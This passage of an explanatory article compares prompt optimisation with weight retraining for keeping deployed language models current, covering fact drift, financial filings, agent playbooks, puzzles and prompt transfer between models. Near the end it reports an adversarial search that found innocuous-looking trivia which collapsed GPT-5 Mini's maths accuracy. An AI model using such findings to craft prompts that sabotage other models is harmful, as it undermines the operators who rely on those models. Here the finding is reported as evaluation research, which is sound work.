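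Over the whole sequence, retraining with GRPO also took longer and cost more, at 19.5 hours and about $151 of computing, than editing text with EFRE, at 3.9 hours and about $14.

### Changed facts on Wikipedia

To test concept drift, which the three-task sequence does not involve, Harrington and colleagues compared four Wikipedia snapshots dated from November 20, 2025 to February 1, 2026. At each of the three steps between snapshots, they gave the methods 500 facts whose values had changed. They then tested the methods on 50 changed facts and, as a control, 50 facts that had stayed the same throughout, such as a writer's place of death.

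GEPA had the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 at the first step and 0.24 at the last, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Harrington and colleagues point out that GEPA chose its prompts by how well they did on changed facts, so it did not penalize prompts that did worse on the rest. ACE showed the same pattern more weakly. SDFT, which changes weights, lost more on stable facts, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved a little on changed facts without losing stable ones.

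These differences are small, since a fall from 0.32 to 0.26 on 50 questions means only three more wrong answers. The methods also received the changes in different forms. For instance, the weight-training methods received questions with answers, while the compression methods received whole articles.

A cleaned version of the test, in the paper's appendix, weakens the result further. Many of the "changes" were only reformatted names or reordered lists. Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then no longer damaged the stable facts, but it did not learn the changed ones either. Most methods scored about the same on changed facts as the untrained model. The best two, SDPO and GRPO, reached about 0.22 at the last step, compared with 0.17 without training. Much of the apparent trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones therefore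 came from noisy data.

No method in either version learned the new facts well enough for an operator to rely on it. The study did not test retrieval, but in *RAG or Learning?* retrieval beat fine-tuning on single dated facts. For a new hotel limit, a dated record is still the better choice.

### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Company filings involve a different kind of drift, in which the link between text and outcome shifts from year to year. The model reads a company's annual report to US regulators and predicts whether its share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each filing year from 2015 to 2020 is one stage, with about 500 filings for training and 50 for testing. Without this training, Qwen3-8B is right about half the time.

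ACE improved on past years but not on future ones, and both GEPA and GRPO got worse on future years. SDFT did best, reaching about 62% on future years near the end of the sequence. However, after the 2019 stage only one future year is left, with 50 test filings, and tossing a coin would get at least 31 of 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time. A model that always predicted a rise would also beat 50% in any year when most shares rose.

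When GEPA revised the prompt, it added general advice on financial analysis that would suit any year. Trading on the revised prompt's predictions for the following year earned less than trading on the original's. Each filing carries only a very weak signal. Training can in principle combine the signals from many filings, whereas a prompt editor like GEPA has to find a pattern and state it in a sentence.

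### Playbooks for agents

Edited text helped agents that operate a simulated Gmail. Each task is a chain of up to ten dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%.

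The models differ, so these figures cannot show whether text or training works better. ACE learned from only 25 to 30 chains, and none were held out for testing, so the playbook may partly consist of solutions to the test tasks. The experiment also does not test outdated entries. The agent's actions change the mailbox's contents, but the app works the same way throughout, so advice on how to use it stays correct.

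### Tasks the system has never met

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether experience makes a system better at new tasks. In each puzzle, the system must work out a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. It works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule returns several times with new grids. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer or requested example and 16 for failing a puzzle. The researchers then freeze the system and test it on new grids for the same 25 rules and on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They measure how much lower its penalty is than that of the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

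Training the weights of Qwen3.5-9B saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones. A library of one tested program per rule saved 65% on familiar rules but only 3% on unfamiliar ones, which is within the margin of error. The model's own notes saved nothing measurable, even on familiar rules.

The trained model had an advantage because it learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had an expert's guidance. Attempts to train it by reinforcement learning or self-distillation failed. But the advantage of imitating a stronger model does not explain the whole gap. When GLM-5.3 Flash wrote the notes and both models had the guidance, the notes saved 34% on familiar rules, compared with 57% from training. On unfamiliar rules, all the note-keeping and program-storing methods saved at most a little.

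Notes would probably have similar strengths and limits in an expense checker. A note with the new €200 limit can correct every hotel decision at once, but adding more notes is unlikely to make the model better at reading a crumpled receipt in a language it handles badly. The puzzle rules never changed, so the experiment does not show whether revising notes or retraining the model would correct an outdated rule faster.

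### Training the prompt and the weights together

An operator with access to the weights can both revise prompts and retrain the model. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between the two. GEPA first optimises a set of four or eight prompts for the current weights. The model is then trained with those prompts for six steps of reinforcement learning, and GEPA revises the prompts for the new weights.

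In one of their tests, HoVer-hard, the model must write a search query that finds the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed with different pairings of weights and prompt.

| Weights | Prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | From joint training | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Optimised after training | 19.3% |
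| Joint training | Original | 11.6% |
| Joint training | Optimised for the untrained model | 17.9% |
| Joint training | From joint training | 21.2% |

The jointly trained weights did best with the prompt developed alongside them. Giving them a prompt optimised for the untrained model lowered the success rate from 21.2% to 17.9%, or about seven fewer of the 221 test problems solved. That prompt still kept about two thirds of the gain over the original prompt.

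A model trained with a prompt can also come to depend on it. On a test of predicting a program's output, the jointly trained model scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which had never had an optimised prompt, scored 38.1%. An operator who trains a model with a long prompt should therefore test carefully before shortening the prompt.

The prompts became less useful as training went on, even though the questions and correct answers stayed the same. When GEPA revised them every 48 steps instead of every six, the score fell from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard and from 42.8% to 39.9% on program output. Revising less often also reduces total optimisation, which could explain the drop, but the timing of the revisions seems to matter more than their number. When Tiwari and colleagues used the full optimisation budget on HoVer-hard prompts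 before training began, the result was no better than with a single ordinary round.

Prompt revision also helped the weights adapt to new tasks. In one run, the task switched every 200 steps, from fact-checking to program output to physics. Reinforcement learning alone scored 20.4% on program output. Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task raised the score to 34.2%, and revising it throughout raised the score to 40.6%.

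### A new model can make an old prompt unsuitable

Replacing a model changes the weights far more than six steps of training do. A prompt that worked well with the old model may therefore work less well with the new one, even if no price, rule or customer has changed. Researchers have tested this by moving optimised prompts between models, with mixed results.

In some experiments, prompts optimised for one model kept most of their benefit when used with another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Liu and colleagues swapped the prompts that EFRE had built for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna scored 67.1 with Qwen's prompts and 69.0 with its own, while Qwen scored 65.0 with Luna's prompts and 63.1 with its own.

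*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a less encouraging experiment, which swapped optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the model's normal prompt. Optimisation does not always help even the model it was meant for. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimisers on eight models. Some combinations solved more chess puzzles than before, some did no better and some did worse.

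How well a prompt transfers to another model may depend on what the prompt contains. A description of the task should help almost any model. For example, one of GEPA's prompts for answering questions in two searches explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed. But optimisers also write corrections for one model's mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues observe that almost all the text added during their training warned against errors the model was making at the time, such as inventing placeholder numbers. Such a warning doesn't help a model that never makes the error. No study has yet tested separately how the two kinds of text transfer between models, so this explanation remains a guess.

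A prompt that looks harmless can severely reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. Placing trivia about honey and dolphins around an instruction on how to format the answer cut its accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses with the placeholder from the instruction instead of an answer. Such failures must be rare when nobody is searching for them, but reading a prompt is clearly not enough to tell how it will affect a particular model.

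When OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 on December 11, the expense checker's hotel limit and mileage rate will be no less accurate, but a line telling the model to add up every receipt twice, written because GPT-5 kept getting totals wrong, may no longer help. Monitoring the incoming claims would not detect this problem because the claims have not changed, and a rise in errors could easily be mistaken for concept drift. The operator should therefore record which model produced each decision. Before switching, they can also run recent claims with known answers through the new model, with and without the lines written to correct the old one. This is much easier if whoever wrote those lines noted which model they were for.
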